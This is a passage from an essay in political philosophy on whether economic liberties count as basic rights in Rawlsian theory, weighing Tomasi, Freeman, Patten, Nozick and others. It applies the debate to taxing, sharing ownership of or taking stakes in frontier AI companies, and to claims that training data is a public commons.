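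| Owning property | Personal property only | Productive property too |
| Using property | Use of personal property | Wider freedom to spend, save and invest |

The longer list is still meant to be moderate. In *Reply to Samuel Freeman*, Tomasi denies that people have a right to keep their whole pre-tax income or to leave a tax-free estate. He says they have a right to "some very significant portion" of that income and to make large bequests. He also allows the state to tax people to pay for schools and a safety net, and to ban price-fixing.

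### Who needs to own a business?

Samuel Freeman, a leading interpreter of Rawls, argues that a liberty can be basic only if all citizens need it for their moral powers. He makes this argument in *Can Economic Liberties Be Basic Liberties?*, an essay for the Bleeding Heart Libertarians blog's 2012 symposium on Tomasi's book. People do not all need to own productive property to direct their own lives, and most seem to manage without ever running a business. If everyone did need such property, the state ought to spread it widely. If everyone needs only the opportunity to own it, Tomasi has to explain why one person's freedom to accumulate unlimited productive wealth is necessary for another person's ability to plan a life. The social democracies of northern Europe do not offer that freedom, yet most of their citizens live self-directed lives.

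Tomasi answers with a comparison to politics. Terry loves campaigning for a presidential candidate, while Tom hates the idea of knocking on strangers' doors. Political liberty is basic for both of them, even though only Terry makes much use of it. In the same way, everyone has an interest in choosing whether to run a business, work for someone else's or join a cooperative. Without a right to productive property, other people could use the state to impose one of these arrangements on everybody.

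Tomasi's comparison supports a weaker conclusion than he wants. Political liberties also define citizens as equals, as Patten notes, so taking away Tom's vote would make him a lesser citizen even if he never used it. A law that let only some people own businesses would insult the rest in a similar way, and many countries once had such laws against women or racial minorities. But a tax on all business owners doesn't do this. Tomasi's reply therefore supports an equal right to own a business under whatever rules apply to everyone. It has some force against a state that bans private firms, but much less against taxes and labour laws, which leave all three arrangements open.

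Rawls could accept much of this without adding to his list of basic liberties. Patten suggests that the right to start a business is plausibly part of the freedom to choose an occupation, which many liberals already treat as basic. That freedom would protect Amy's decision to open a shop but would not exempt its earnings from tax.

Freeman's condition may be too strict. Von Platz points out that a liberty can be basic even if only some citizens need it, and gives the example of reproductive rights, which women might need to develop their moral powers. Tomasi could then argue that people like Amy need economic liberty even if the nurse does not. But Amy worked out what she wanted, saved for it and earned a good credit rating before she owned any business. The shop fulfilled her plan, but she probably did not need it to become capable of making one.

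Tomasi's best argument in the exchange is that Rawls treats religion and work inconsistently. Nobody would call it religious liberty if a law let people choose their religion but dictated how many days a week they could attend services. Yet Rawls protects the choice of an occupation and leaves its terms to the legislature. Tomasi thinks Rawls's followers must either accept weak protection for religion or explain why work is different.

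Patten gives some reasons to treat conscience differently. Religious and moral commitments often feel like obligations that a person cannot bargain away, and they are especially central to autonomy. Nearly everyone also has some moral outlook, whereas many people have no ambition to run a business. The point about obligation is persuasive, but the point about how many people have a moral outlook is weaker against Tomasi's claim about work, because almost everyone with a job cares about the hours.

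A better answer starts from another point Hart made in 1973, that when everybody gets a liberty, each person gains the freedom to use it but also has to live with other people using it. Suppose a hundred workers would all prefer a forty-hour week. If each bargains alone, each may accept sixty hours for fear that the employer will hire someone more willing. A legal limit or a union agreement gives them the week they wanted and more control over the rest of their lives. The freedom to attend services on any day of the week rarely puts similar pressure on other believers. Whether a right to negotiate one's own terms gives people more control over their lives therefore depends on their bargaining power, and a right that helps some workers may hurt others.

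Freeman adds that a limit on hours mainly restricts employers, because workers can usually take a second job or work overtime at a higher rate. This is true of many labour laws, but a strict cap on total hours would restrict workers too.

### Enough freedom, or as much as possible

Tomasi also seems to have changed Rawls's test. Von Platz collects passages in which Tomasi looks for the set of liberties that "most fully" allows people to develop as self-authors. Rawls required only that people be able to develop their moral powers adequately, and expressly denied that his list was meant to maximise those powers or anything else. It is much easier to show that owning a business makes a life more self-directed than to show that nobody could be adequately self-directed without it.

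Rawls gave two reasons for requiring adequate rather than maximum development of the two moral powers. First, nobody knows what a maximum sense of justice would be, or how to maximise both powers at once. Second, people want to live the life they have chosen, such as raising children or studying beetles, more than they want to develop their capacity for choosing one, so they need only enough of that capacity to live that life.

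On this reading, Rawls protected personal property and choice of occupation because other basic liberties would be insecure without them, not because they give people more ways to live. They therefore do not help Tomasi either, and his charge of inconsistency fails. This shows only that Tomasi misread Rawls. Someone might still think that justice should promote as much self-authorship as possible. Von Platz considers that a respectable principle, close to views held by Kant and John Stuart Mill, but it is not the starting point Tomasi says he shares with Rawls.

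The adequacy test has its own problem, since very few liberties may be strictly necessary for adequate moral powers. Dissidents in dictatorships have developed a keen sense of justice without free speech, and people have formed deep convictions under governments that persecuted them. In *Against the Moral Powers Test of Basic Liberty*, the philosopher Jason Brennan argues that too little liberty clearly passes the test to make a society liberal. He thinks Rawls's followers must abandon the test or change it radically.

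*What Are Basic Liberties?*, by Stephen McLeod and Attila Tanyi, argues that the necessity requirement wrongly excludes some forms of freedom of movement, and proposes replacing it with a test based on probability. Because some accepted liberties would still fail that test, the paper also relies on the idea that a government must be able to justify its power to its citizens. A looser test would make it easier for free speech to qualify, but it might also admit more economic liberties. Rawls's defenders must apply the same test to business ownership as to the liberties they want to keep.

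Tomasi argues that political power is legitimate only if citizens can assess and endorse the principles behind it, and he claims that they need economic liberties to develop this ability. This argument does not depend on maximising anything. Von Platz replies that a minimum wage or an inheritance tax does not stop people from judging the laws they live under. This seems right, since voters in countries with high taxes argue about taxation as competently as anyone else.

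Tomasi also argues from self-respect, using the political scientist Charles Murray's example of a janitor who supports a family. Tomasi thinks the janitor loses the sense of having done something important if the state would have provided for the family anyway. But Patten observes that a father does not care for his children any less because their mother would have stepped in if he had failed. And if the risk of failure is real, some janitors will fail and their children will suffer.

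### The price of priority

Calling a liberty basic also has drawbacks. Freeman argues that if economic liberties had the priority Rawls gives to free speech, the state could not tax people to fund schools or pensions, because it would be doing so for the sake of opportunity and welfare rather than basic liberty. It also could not ban price-fixing to make markets work better or take land for a railway. Even the classical liberal economists, who wanted very free markets, allowed governments to do such things.

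Tomasi replies that economic liberties are strict only within a limited scope, which is determined by self-authorship, the idea of being the author of one's life. Rawls limits free speech in a similar way when he treats advertising as less central than political argument, so Tomasi can reasonably do the same. But self-authorship doesn't determine where the limit lies, such as whether a "very significant portion" of income means 50% or 80%.

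Patten poses a dilemma for Tomasi. If economic liberties have full priority, they threaten the safety net that Tomasi wants to keep. If they have only some extra weight, they no longer have the same status as freedom of conscience, and Rawls could agree that a state needs a good reason to interfere with Amy's shop. There may be a position in between, but Tomasi would have to explain why a tax on Amy's earnings may be used to support the destitute but not to give her neighbours' children a more equal start in life.

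Patten also objects to the idea that a liberty is basic because people find the activity meaningful. Some people find the most meaning in sport, art, guns or running a workplace with their colleagues. If the state protected all these activities as basic liberties, the list would become very long and the priority of basic liberties would mean little. If it protected only business on this ground, it would be favouring one way of life.

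To show what people need besides liberty, Patten imagines Betsy, who has the same ambition as Amy but cannot get a loan, so she can never open a shop even though the law allows it. Giving economic liberties priority makes it harder to help her, because the state must raise the money from people like Amy. Patten concludes that economic liberties matter a good deal but that the state should balance them against other things people need to direct their lives.

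Betsy's case is not decisive on its own. A writer too poor to publish a book has free speech but can do little with it, and nobody concludes that free speech is not basic. Rawls distinguishes having a liberty from what it is worth to a person. Von Platz uses this distinction against another of Freeman's arguments, that the full range of economic liberties would leave some people too poor to develop their moral powers. Even basic liberties may be limited when that is necessary to give everyone an adequate set of them, so Tomasi could allow the state to prevent such extreme cases. But Betsy's case differs from the writer's in a way that helps Patten, because protecting Amy's income directly reduces what the state can spend on Betsy, while protecting one person's speech rarely stops the state from helping another person publish.

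Some of Rawls's more recent defenders have tried to supply the missing argument by reinterpreting the criterion so that it excludes contract rights and productive property. On one promising version, a liberty would qualify as basic if giving it to everyone, with full priority, helped all citizens form and pursue a plan of life. Free speech would pass, because one person's speech seldom prevents another from forming a plan. An unlimited right of contract would probably fail, because employers could use it to refuse to hire people with disabilities or members of an unpopular minority. But Tomasi defends only limited contract rights, so the argument would have to show that these also do this kind of harm.

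In 2013 von Platz called the dispute a stalemate in which neither Rawls nor Tomasi had proved his case, but put the burden of proof on those who want a longer list of basic rights. That is fair, because anything added to the list limits what voters may decide and what the state may do for people like Betsy. On the arguments so far, there is a good case for giving some protection to a right to start a business, and a much weaker case for protecting a right to keep most of what the business earns.

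### A right to work instead of a right to own

In his later *Rawls's Underestimation of the Importance of Economic Agency and Economic Rights*, von Platz still rejects Tomasi's conclusion but now agrees that Rawls neglected economic life. Rawls describes society as a system of cooperation, and cooperation consists largely of work. Of Rawls's two moral powers, the capacity for a conception of the good explains why people cooperate, and the capacity for a sense of justice explains how they can do so fairly, but neither enables anyone to build a house or nurse a patient. Von Platz therefore adds a third moral power, the capacity to do productive work with others.

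If this is a moral power, the liberties and supports it requires are basic rights. They could include access to productive work, the education needed for it, and healthcare that keeps people able to do it. They do not include owning a company. A right to work may even count against concentrated ownership, because access to work is not secure if it depends entirely on the discretion of a few owners.

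The change would matter when rights conflict. Suppose a professional association refuses to admit certain workers and so keeps them out of a trade. Under Rawls's original theory, freedom of association would take priority because access to work falls only under the second principle. Under the amended theory, both would be basic rights, and the law would have to find a compromise between them.

This is a more natural extension of Rawls than Tomasi's, since nearly everyone needs to be able to contribute something, while few people need to own productive property. But it makes an existing problem worse, because if the capacity to work is part of what makes people equal citizens, the theory seems to give lower standing to people whose disabilities prevent them from working. Von Platz admits he may not have an adequate answer. It is also unclear whether unpaid care counts as productive work. It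 surely should, but a right of access to paid employment would do little for someone who spends twenty years looking after a disabled child.

In *Basic Economic Liberties*, Cowen (2023) draws on Adam Smith to link commerce to the moral powers in a different way, arguing that buying and selling teach people mutual trust and respect as nothing else can. Trade probably does teach these habits, since a shopkeeper who cheats customers will soon lose them. The claim that nothing else can is harder to believe, because people also learn trust in families, schools and sports teams. A high tax rate also wouldn't stop the shopkeeper from learning the same lesson.

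### Does pre-tax income belong to the earner?

Robert Nozick rejected Rawls's whole approach in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He held that people have rights before any state exists, and that a distribution of property is just if it came about by legitimate steps from an earlier just distribution, regardless of how equal it is or how it affects anyone's moral powers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* explains that Nozick accepted only a minimal state, which protects life, liberty, property and contracts.

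Nozick's best-known sentence on tax is "Taxation of earnings from labor is on a par with forced labor". Suppose someone works forty hours a week and pays a quarter of the wages in tax to help the poor. The worker in effect spends ten of those hours working for other people, and Nozick thought this was like making someone work ten hours for the poor without pay.

In a further argument, reproduced in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2024), Nozick compares people who want goods with people who want leisure. Suppose one colleague works on Saturdays to pay for a boat, while another spends Saturdays fishing from the riverbank. Almost nobody thinks the state may force the second to work on Saturdays for the needy. Nozick asks why it may then take part of the first colleague's Saturday pay for the same purpose.

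One answer is that a tax leaves people much freer than forced labour does. The state doesn't tell the boat lover which job to do or whether to work on Saturday. Nozick could reply that people have to earn a living, so they can't avoid the tax altogether, and that forced work is still forced when people can choose among several kinds of it. But control over a person's time and body is a large part of what makes forced labour so bad, and an income tax gives the state little of that control.

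According to *Taxation, Forced Labor, and Theft*, Nozick allows whatever taxation the minimal state needs, but his arguments, applied consistently, might rule out even that. A worker loses an hour's wages whether the tax funds police or pensions, so Nozick would need to show that the minimal state may compel people to pay for protection and nothing else. The comparison with forced labour is also little help against taxes on income that nobody worked for, such as an inheritance. To object to those taxes, Nozick has to rely entirely on the claim that people own whatever they acquire legitimately.

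His claim still has defenders, including Moore (2021) in a later paper, *Taxation, Forced Labor, and Theft*. Followers of Rawls tend to set the claim aside because they do not believe in natural property rights, but this reason will not persuade anyone who does. Much of the disagreement is about whether wages belong to the worker before the state taxes them.

In *The Myth of Ownership* (2002), Liam Murphy and Thomas Nagel argue that people do not own their pretax income, because markets depend on government and government depends on taxes. Without taxes, an engineer with a salary of $100,000 would have no courts to enforce her contract, no police to protect her savings, and probably no employer able to pay such a salary. She would therefore not have had the $100,000 if the state had left her alone. In their view, she owns whatever the law leaves her with, provided that the whole system of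 property and tax is just. Murphy and Nagel use the term "everyday libertarianism" for the assumption that the full $100,000 is hers and the state takes, say, $30,000 of it, and they think this assumption distorts most public debate about tax.

Nozick's supporters can object that people owned things before there were tax offices. Someone who clears unused land and grows wheat on it seems to have a better claim to the wheat than a neighbour who did nothing. That is plausible for wheat, but the argument is much harder to extend to a modern salary, which depends on company law, banks and a currency. It also leaves open how much the farmer owes for a shared defence against thieves.

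A more worrying objection is that if the law defines ownership, a state could take a critic's house by rewriting the definition. Murphy and Nagel can answer this because they require the system to be just, and a system that punishes critics is not. People also build their lives around the existing rules, which is a strong reason not to change them suddenly. But these limits come from a theory of justice, which the claim that property depends on law does not supply.

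Tomasi can therefore accept nearly everything Murphy and Nagel say. He claims only that a just system would let people keep a large part of their pre-tax income because self-authorship requires it, not that they own all of it. If Murphy and Nagel are right, Nozick cannot object to a tax merely because it takes part of someone's wages, but Rawls and Tomasi still disagree about which property rules free and equal citizens need.

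## What the classification permits and forbids

If economic liberties are basic rights, a legislature may rewrite the rules of ownership only to protect basic liberties. Otherwise, it may also do so for ordinary economic reasons. This classification matters a great deal for a scheme that takes control of an AI company, but less for one that collects money.

### If economic liberties are not basic

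On Rawls's view, the legislature decides who may own companies and on what terms. Under the difference principle, it should prefer the arrangement that most helps the worst off over time, so whether it should share out AI profits depends on whether doing so would help them most.

Suppose the poorest receive the $42 billion in tax that the model company pays in its good year. If Congress raised the rate from 21% to 60% and nothing else changed, the tax would raise $120 billion, and the difference principle would require the increase. But if the company then invested so much less that its profit fell to $60 billion, the tax would raise only $36 billion, and the poorest would receive $6 billion less than before. A full comparison would also count wages and prices. Senator Rounds's warning that taxing AI will slow it down is therefore relevant under the difference principle, but only as a prediction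 that needs testing.

Owners would still have some protection. Personal property and the rule of law are on Rawls's list, so the state could not seize a founder's home or confiscate a company's assets to punish its managers without a trial.

### The fair value of political liberty

Rawls's second reason for redistribution is that wealth can bring political power. Two citizens may have the same rights to vote and stand for office, but these rights are much more useful to the one who can pay for a national advertising campaign. Rawls therefore requires that the political liberties have their "fair value", meaning that everyone has a fair opportunity to hold office and influence political decisions, whatever their economic position.

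No other basic liberty gets this guarantee. A rich believer can build a cathedral without making a poor believer's prayers less effective, and a state that paid for everyone's cathedrals would invite religious conflict. In politics, however, offices and public attention are limited, so people with more money can crowd others out, and the winners write the laws that govern everything else.

The fair value of the political liberties is part of Rawls's first principle, so it outranks the difference principle. If the poorest would have $25,000 a year in a society where a few AI shareholders dominate elections, and $24,000 in one where they don't, Rawls would have to choose the second. Concentrated AI wealth could therefore make redistribution a duty even if redistribution left the poorest with slightly less money.

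Hwang reported that billionaires spent $378 million to defeat California's wealth tax in 2026. An investor with 10% of the model company could pay for a campaign of that size with less than 0.4% of the holding. After a 50% stock tax, it would still take less than 0.8% of what remained. Halving a very large fortune does little to limit its owner's political influence, so a scheme meant to protect fair value would have to break up such fortunes or keep them out of politics.

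Rawls leaned towards keeping large fortunes out of politics through public funding of campaigns and limits on donations. Such rules must not favour any political doctrine, burden some groups unduly, or restrict speech much more than an equally effective alternative would. If they worked, protecting the fair value of political liberties would give no further reason to take anyone's shares.

### If economic liberties are basic

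Tomasi's longer list protects running a business as well as owning one, so it rules out a law that makes people give up control of their company to benefit the economy or reduce inequality. The Bleeding Heart Libertarians post *Property-Owning Democracy is Unjust, Free-Market Fairness is Not* defends this position and applies it to trade unions, arguing that a shop owner's employees may organise but have no right to expropriate her shop.

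The same post still requires that the worst off have a large bundle of goods, such as healthcare, education and income, though not necessarily the largest any system could give them. The social minimum that Tomasi accepts could become expensive if AI put many people out of work. A tax that took 46% of the model company's profit in a good year might then be acceptable, if the money paid for basic needs and the shareholders kept a large part of their income. A tax meant only to narrow the gap between rich and poor would not be acceptable.

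| Scheme | If economic liberties are not basic | If they are basic, as Tomasi argues |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pledge | Allowed, but it cannot replace a tax that justice requires, because the company decides whether to give and how much | Allowed, because giving profit away is a use of economic liberty |
| Cash tax | Allowed, and required where it does most for the worst off or protects fair value | Allowed to fund a social minimum; forbidden if its only aim is to reduce inequality |
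| Stock tax | Allowed if it serves the worst off or fair value better than a cash tax would | Forbidden if owners lose control; a small non-voting stake is closer to an ordinary tax |
| Stake by agreement | Allowed, unless the company is buying political favour | Allowed if the company could really have refused |
| Purchase at market value | Allowed, but it changes who controls the company without making the sellers poorer | Allowed from willing sellers; forbidden if it forces owners to give up a business they run |

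The last row differs most from American law, which allows forced sales for public use at market value. If running one's own business is a basic liberty, a fair price does not justify forcing Amy to sell her shop, because she would still lose it, just as citizens who sold their votes at a generous price would still have no vote.

### Founders, companies and passive shareholders

The table assumes that somebody's basic liberty is at stake, but the moral powers belong to people. A company has no view of what makes life worth living, so any basic economic liberty it has must come from the people behind it. Rights that come from people in this way can still be strong. A newspaper company's freedom to publish comes from its writers and readers, who need it badly. The strength of an AI company's claim therefore depends on how much the people behind it need its property to direct their own lives.

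In the model company, the founder who runs it owns 60% of the shares, and a retired teacher owns 100 shares. A 50% stock tax cuts the founder's votes to 30%, so the other shareholders can now replace the founder as head of the company. Tomasi's argument about Amy condemns this loss of control. The teacher's shares fall in value from $100,000 to $50,000, which is a serious loss, but the teacher never had any real say in the company. A cash tax of the same size would have done the teacher the same harm.

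Tomasi can reply that saving and investing are also ways of directing one's life. That gives the teacher a good reason to object to losing half of a retirement fund, but the objection is to the amount taken. The case against a stock tax as such is therefore strongest for a company its founder controls, and fairly weak for one owned mostly by pension funds. A legislature could respond by taking non-voting shares or exempting small holdings.

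Even the founder's claim may not extend from a pet shop to a trillion-dollar company. The political theorists Martin O'Neill and Thad Williamson, quoted in Bleeding Heart Libertarians, accept a basic right to control productive property "such as a small business". A right of that scope would protect Amy but let the legislature decide how to treat the model company.

### Layman's argument for heavier redistribution

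Layman (2016), in *The Fair Value of Economic Liberty*, agrees with Tomasi that economic liberties are basic, but thinks this calls for much more redistribution than Tomasi wants. Political liberties need a guaranteed fair value because their usefulness depends on how much money a person has compared with others. If economic liberties are also basic and depend on relative wealth in the same way, they need the same guarantee.

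Layman imagines Amy, who is saving for her first shop, and a rival, Andy, who is just as talented and hard-working but has inherited several million dollars. Andy opens a chain of luxurious pet spas and corners the market. Both have the same legal freedom, but Andy's is worth far more, partly at Amy's expense. She could try another trade, but Andy could outspend her there too. To correct this, the state would have to tax and redistribute until people with similar talents and ambitions had roughly equal chances in business. Layman gives no figures but is sure that this would take more redistribution than the United States now has.

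Tomasi might answer that everyone needs only adequate economic opportunities, and that a growing market will provide them. Layman replies by imagining an America in which slavery never ended, but the slaveholders became so generous that the people they enslaved had better economic options than any other system could offer. This arrangement would still be an outrage, because those options would depend on the slaveholders' wishes. A milder form of this objection applies to voluntary giving by AI companies. A binding windfall clause partly meets the objection, because the company cannot stop paying when it changes its mind, but the company still chose the terms.

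Tomasi's defenders can reply that a right to own capital is not a right to protection from competition. But Bleeding Heart Libertarians also complain that Rawls's preferred economy would "fail to guarantee the fair value of economic liberty". Anyone who makes that complaint accepts that the fair value of economic liberty should be guaranteed, which is the premise Layman needs.

The comparison between markets and elections is imperfect because a country can have many pet shops but only one president at a time, and because a successful business often creates openings for others. The comparison works better for frontier AI, where even a talented newcomer can hardly compete without billions of dollars for chips and electricity.

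Even if the argument succeeds, it may not help the people whom AI harms most. Fair value concerns equal chances among people with similar talents, so a translator whose skills no longer earn anything could have the same chances as every other translator and still be poor. The difference principle would help the translator directly, but Layman concludes that it has no role once economic liberties are basic, because taxing people beyond what fair value requires would sacrifice a liberty for an economic gain. Tomasi's social minimum might help the translator more than Layman's equal chances would.

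### Two economies that Rawls could accept

Rawls did not think taxing the rich and supporting the poor would be enough. In later work he compared five kinds of economy and rejected three: unregulated capitalism, a Soviet-style command economy and the capitalist welfare state. The welfare state gives people a minimum income but lets a few people control the economy and much of politics.

The two remaining systems are property-owning democracy and liberal socialism. O'Neill (2022), in *Social Justice and Economic Systems*, lists the aims of property-owning democracy as spreading the ownership of capital widely, stopping families from passing on unequal advantages, and protecting politics from money. Under liberal socialism, society owns the productive assets, but firms still compete in markets and people choose their own jobs. Workers might elect their managers.

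A stock tax could serve either system, depending on who ends up with the shares. If the model company issued a billion new shares and the government divided them among 340 million Americans, each person would get about three, worth roughly $1,470. That would be a small step towards property-owning democracy. If a public fund kept the shares instead, that would be a step towards liberal socialism.

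Individual shares are easy to sell, so ownership could soon become concentrated again. Russia gave its citizens privatisation vouchers in 1992, and many sold them cheaply. A property-owning democracy would therefore need continuing taxes on inheritance and large gifts in addition to a one-time handout.

O'Neill thinks Rawls was wrong to present the two systems as alternatives. The economist James Meade, from whom Rawls took much of the idea, wanted to spread private wealth and build up public wealth at the same time, while keeping the welfare state. Meade expected technology to shift income from workers to owners, and wanted everyone to gain from the shift both as an individual owner and as a citizen. Meade's approach is sensible for AI, since a public fund could pay everyone a dividend while individuals also held shares.

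Ownership also doesn't fully determine how a company is run. O'Neill points out that private firms can give their workers a say and that publicly owned firms can be run from the top. A fund that held half of the model company without voting would change who received the profit, but not how the company treated its staff or customers.

### Should the constitution choose between them?

Rawls declined to choose for every country because he thought the answer depended on a society's history, institutions and particular problems, and that philosophical argument was unlikely to persuade either side. He also thought that principles for regulating economic inequality generally make poor constitutional rules. In his view, a constitution should secure the basic liberties and a fair political process, and leave other matters, including the regulation of economic inequality, to legislators.

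Edmundson, in *Fair Value of Political Liberty and Ownership of the Means of Production*, argues that Rawls's own principles require choosing socialism. Great wealth tends to turn into political power, which its owners use to gain more wealth. Limits on campaign spending will not stop this, because the rich can influence the legislators who write the limits and the judges who interpret them. Rawls's first principle of justice includes the fair value of political liberty, so Edmundson argues that people designing a constitution should not rely on later legislators to protect it. They should put the most important productive assets in public ownership from the start. This would not affect small businesses.

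*The Property Question* (Edmundson 2018) includes land, minerals, the financial system and major industrial facilities among the assets in question, and the list changes with technology. Coal mining was on the list in Britain in 1945 but is not now. Frontier AI would be a natural addition if most people came to need it to earn a living. On this view, the Sanders bill would not go far enough, because it leaves half of each company in private hands.

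The argument about political power is strong, but the remedy has two weaknesses. First, Edmundson expects the state normally to compensate the owners it replaces. If it paid the model company's shareholders $1 trillion, they would have as much money to spend on politics as before, and it would be easier to spend. Second, a government that ran the leading AI company could use it against the opposition. Rawls warned that a socialist state must keep political parties independent of "government control and bureaucratic power". Edmundson prefers public ownership partly because it is easy to verify, whereas nobody can measure political influence precisely. But verifying that the public owns a company does not show that citizens have equal influence over it.

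Kerr (2013), in *Property-Owning Democracy and the Priority of Liberty*, proposes instead to give access to capital and productive resources the same rank as civil and political rights, above everything in Rawls's second principle. Like Tomasi, Kerr treats an economic right as basic, but it is a right to obtain capital rather than to keep it. A government could not then refuse people access merely because growth would be faster if a few companies owned everything. Cash benefits alone would not satisfy such a right, though shares, start-up grants or cheap computing time might. The main difficulty would be deciding how much access is enough.

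Layman and Kerr both show that classifying an economic right as basic does not necessarily protect large fortunes. The protection depends largely on whether the right is to keep property or to have a real chance to acquire and use it.

### From *Lochner* to *Carolene Products*

American judges once came close to treating economic liberty as basic. In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the Supreme Court voted five to four to strike down a New York law that limited bakery workers to sixty hours a week. It held that the Constitution's protection of "liberty" included the freedom of employers and workers to agree on hours. Justice Holmes dissented, writing that a constitution "is not intended to embody a particular economic theory".

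For the next three decades the Court struck down many economic laws on this ground, though it upheld many others. It changed course in 1937 and allowed a minimum wage for women. In *United States v. Carolene Products* (1938), it upheld a federal ban on shipping skimmed milk mixed with vegetable fat across state lines, and said that ordinary economic regulation needs only a rational basis. Since then, legislatures have had nearly as much freedom over working hours and prices as Rawls would give them.

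But the Court had not adopted a theory of justice, and it could not remove the Takings Clause. Later judges could abandon the freedom of contract in *Lochner* because it was an interpretation of the word "liberty", whereas the duty to pay for property is in the Constitution's text. A footnote in *Carolene Products* also suggested that judges should be less deferential when a law appears to violate a specific prohibition in the first ten amendments, and the Takings Clause is in the Fifth.

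A return to *Lochner* would probably do little to protect AI companies from cash taxes. The Court of that era struck down labour laws in the name of economic liberty, but it still upheld the corporation tax in 1911, the progressive income tax in 1916 and Washington State's ruinous margarine tax in 1934.

A right can therefore be missing from Rawls's list and still be very secure in law. To remove the Takings Clause, two-thirds of both houses of Congress would normally have to propose an amendment and 38 states would have to ratify it. Edmundson considers private ownership of productive assets almost as entrenched as each state's equal representation in the Senate. Few people think that equal representation is a basic liberty, yet the Constitution forbids taking it away from a state without its consent. Constitutions entrench some rules because they were part of a bargain, or because people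 need to plan around them. Entrenchment can also protect public ownership. Portugal's constitution once declared the nationalisations that followed its 1974 revolution irreversible, although that settlement did not last.

Rawls's first principle includes the fair value of political liberties, but in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) the Supreme Court struck down limits on campaign spending and rejected restricting some people's speech to strengthen other people's voices. In *First National Bank v. Bellotti* (1978), it struck down a Massachusetts law that stopped companies from spending money on most referendums. Rawls called the two decisions "profoundly dismaying". If AI wealth starts to dominate politics, these decisions and the Takings Clause mean that Congress cannot cap what shareholders spend on their own campaigning and probably cannot take their shares without compensation. It can still limit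 donations to candidates, offer public money for campaigns, and tax large incomes and inheritances in cash.

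## Checking the analogy between an AI company and ordinary property

Most people can see that it would be wrong for a government to take half of a family's house without paying for it. Opponents of the Sanders bill, including Ilya Somin, say that taking half of an AI company's stock is no different. A judge would compare the two only on the features that matter to takings law. Someone deciding whether the bill is fair might also consider how the owners got the property, or how much power it gives them over other people. So the comparison could be sound legally but not morally, or the reverse.

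### Built on other people's work

A family usually gets its house by paying the previous owner. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders argues that AI developers instead built their models from other people's books, songs, journalism, computer code and conversations, mostly without asking or paying, and that the public therefore deserves a share of the result.

This argument combines two complaints that RadicalxChange's *Two Radical Ways to Share AI Ownership* (2026) separates. One is an individual complaint, such as a novelist's that a company used a particular book without payment, and the other is society's complaint that a few firms are capturing value that everyone helped to create.

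In an essay in Reason, Somin argues that people whose work a company used illegally can sue for damages, whereas a government that takes the company's stock does nothing for them. He also argues that every product depends on inherited knowledge. Houses, cars and refrigerators all rely on earlier science, and his own work on democracy uses ideas from ancient Greece. If relying on earlier knowledge were enough to justify confiscation, he argues, the government could confiscate almost anything.

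American law supports Somin on this point. In *Wetherbee v. Green* (1871), a man cut down trees on someone else's land, apparently believing he had permission, and made them into barrel hoops. The timber was worth about $25 and the hoops nearly $700. Michigan's supreme court held that if he had acted in good faith, he could keep the hoops and pay for the timber. A deliberate thief would have had to give the hoops to the landowner, not the state.

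Anthropic agreed to pay rights holders about $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. Bearer-Friend and Polcz mention another settlement, in which the facial recognition company Clearview gave a 23% ownership stake to the people who had sued it. But those people had legal claims of their own, and the Treasury has none.

Public funding of research does not give the government a share either. Under a 1980 law, universities and companies can usually keep the patents on inventions they make with federal grants, and the government mainly gets a free licence for its own use.

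### Why paying individuals doesn't work

In *Collective ownership of AI*, the political theorist Markus Furendal (2024) takes the moral complaint more seriously than Somin does, but agrees that part of it can be addressed without changing ownership. Furendal gives the example of Greg Rutkowski, a digital artist whose fantasy pictures had an outsized influence on early image generators. Rutkowski can point to particular works, so a licensing scheme could pay for them.

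Most people can't do this. Their old forum posts, photos and clicks are worth almost nothing separately and become valuable only in huge collections. Some companies help people sell their personal data, and most users earn $5 to $15 a month.

It is also hard to say what people agreed to. Programmers had answered each other's questions on Stack Overflow since 2008, and the site then sold AI developers access to the answers. When contributors complained, the site pointed to a clause in its terms of service that made the answers its property. Many had accepted that clause before anyone thought of forum posts as training data.

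RadicalxChange is more hopeful about payment. It wants Congress to let creators bargain with AI companies as a group, as farmers have been able to do with buyers since 1922. That would help novelists and photographers, who now risk breaking antitrust law if they negotiate together, but it would do little for someone who has written only a few restaurant reviews.

Furendal therefore suggests treating the data as a commons, a resource that belongs to everybody. On this view, people are owed something as members of the public, whether or not a company used anything they wrote. The comparison is with the enclosure of English common land, which *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* (Williams, 2026) dates to roughly 1600 to 1800. Landowners fenced off fields where villagers had grazed animals and gathered firewood, and the villagers generally lost those rights. In the 1790s Thomas Paine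 proposed paying everyone a sum at the age of 21 to compensate them for the private ownership of land.

The obvious objection to the enclosure analogy is that a fence keeps the villagers' cows out, while a company that copies a website leaves the original in place. Williams accepts this difference. Furendal considers a comparison more favorable to AI companies, in which data is a stream and the companies have built power stations on it. In this comparison, they own the electricity because they did the work, and others can still use the water.

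Furendal replies that the first AI companies got the best data at a price no later company will get, because AI-written pages that may make models worse now fill the web, and news sites are losing the income that paid for good writing. The point about news sites is strong because the industry has left identifiable people worse off. The point about training looks weaker now, since developers have built much better models since 2024 with the help of AI-generated data.

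Another difficulty with calling public knowledge a commons is that anyone may make money from a work in the public domain. *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* (2025) observes that patents and copyrights expire because knowledge ultimately belongs to the public, and concludes that AI should not be reserved for people who can afford it. But a publisher who sells *Pride and Prejudice*, which is in the public domain, owes the public nothing beyond ordinary tax.

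### Does the argument prove too much?

Furendal doesn't deny that every generation builds on what earlier ones left behind. The philosopher Philippe Van Parijs, whom Furendal quotes, goes further and treats taxes as a fee that all producers pay for using this inheritance. So Somin is right that the argument covers refrigerators, but a supporter can accept that and favor taxing refrigerator makers too. The argument can't easily justify taking half of one industry and leaving the others alone.

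To single out AI, Sanders needs to show how it differs from other products. The best candidate is that a model can replace the people whose work went into it. A translator's published translations help to train a system that customers then use instead of hiring the translator, whereas refrigerators rely on physicists' research but don't replace physicists. This is a good reason to help translators, but it is less clear that it entitles everyone else to a share.

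Even if the public has a claim, someone has to decide how large it is. Williams cites research estimating that paying people to write the training material would be the largest cost of making a major model, and infers that most of a model's value comes from that material. But cost differs from value, and an expensive encyclopedia may add little to a model that has already learned the same facts elsewhere. Bearer-Friend and Polcz say that models would be worthless without the public's data, but models would also be worthless without chips.

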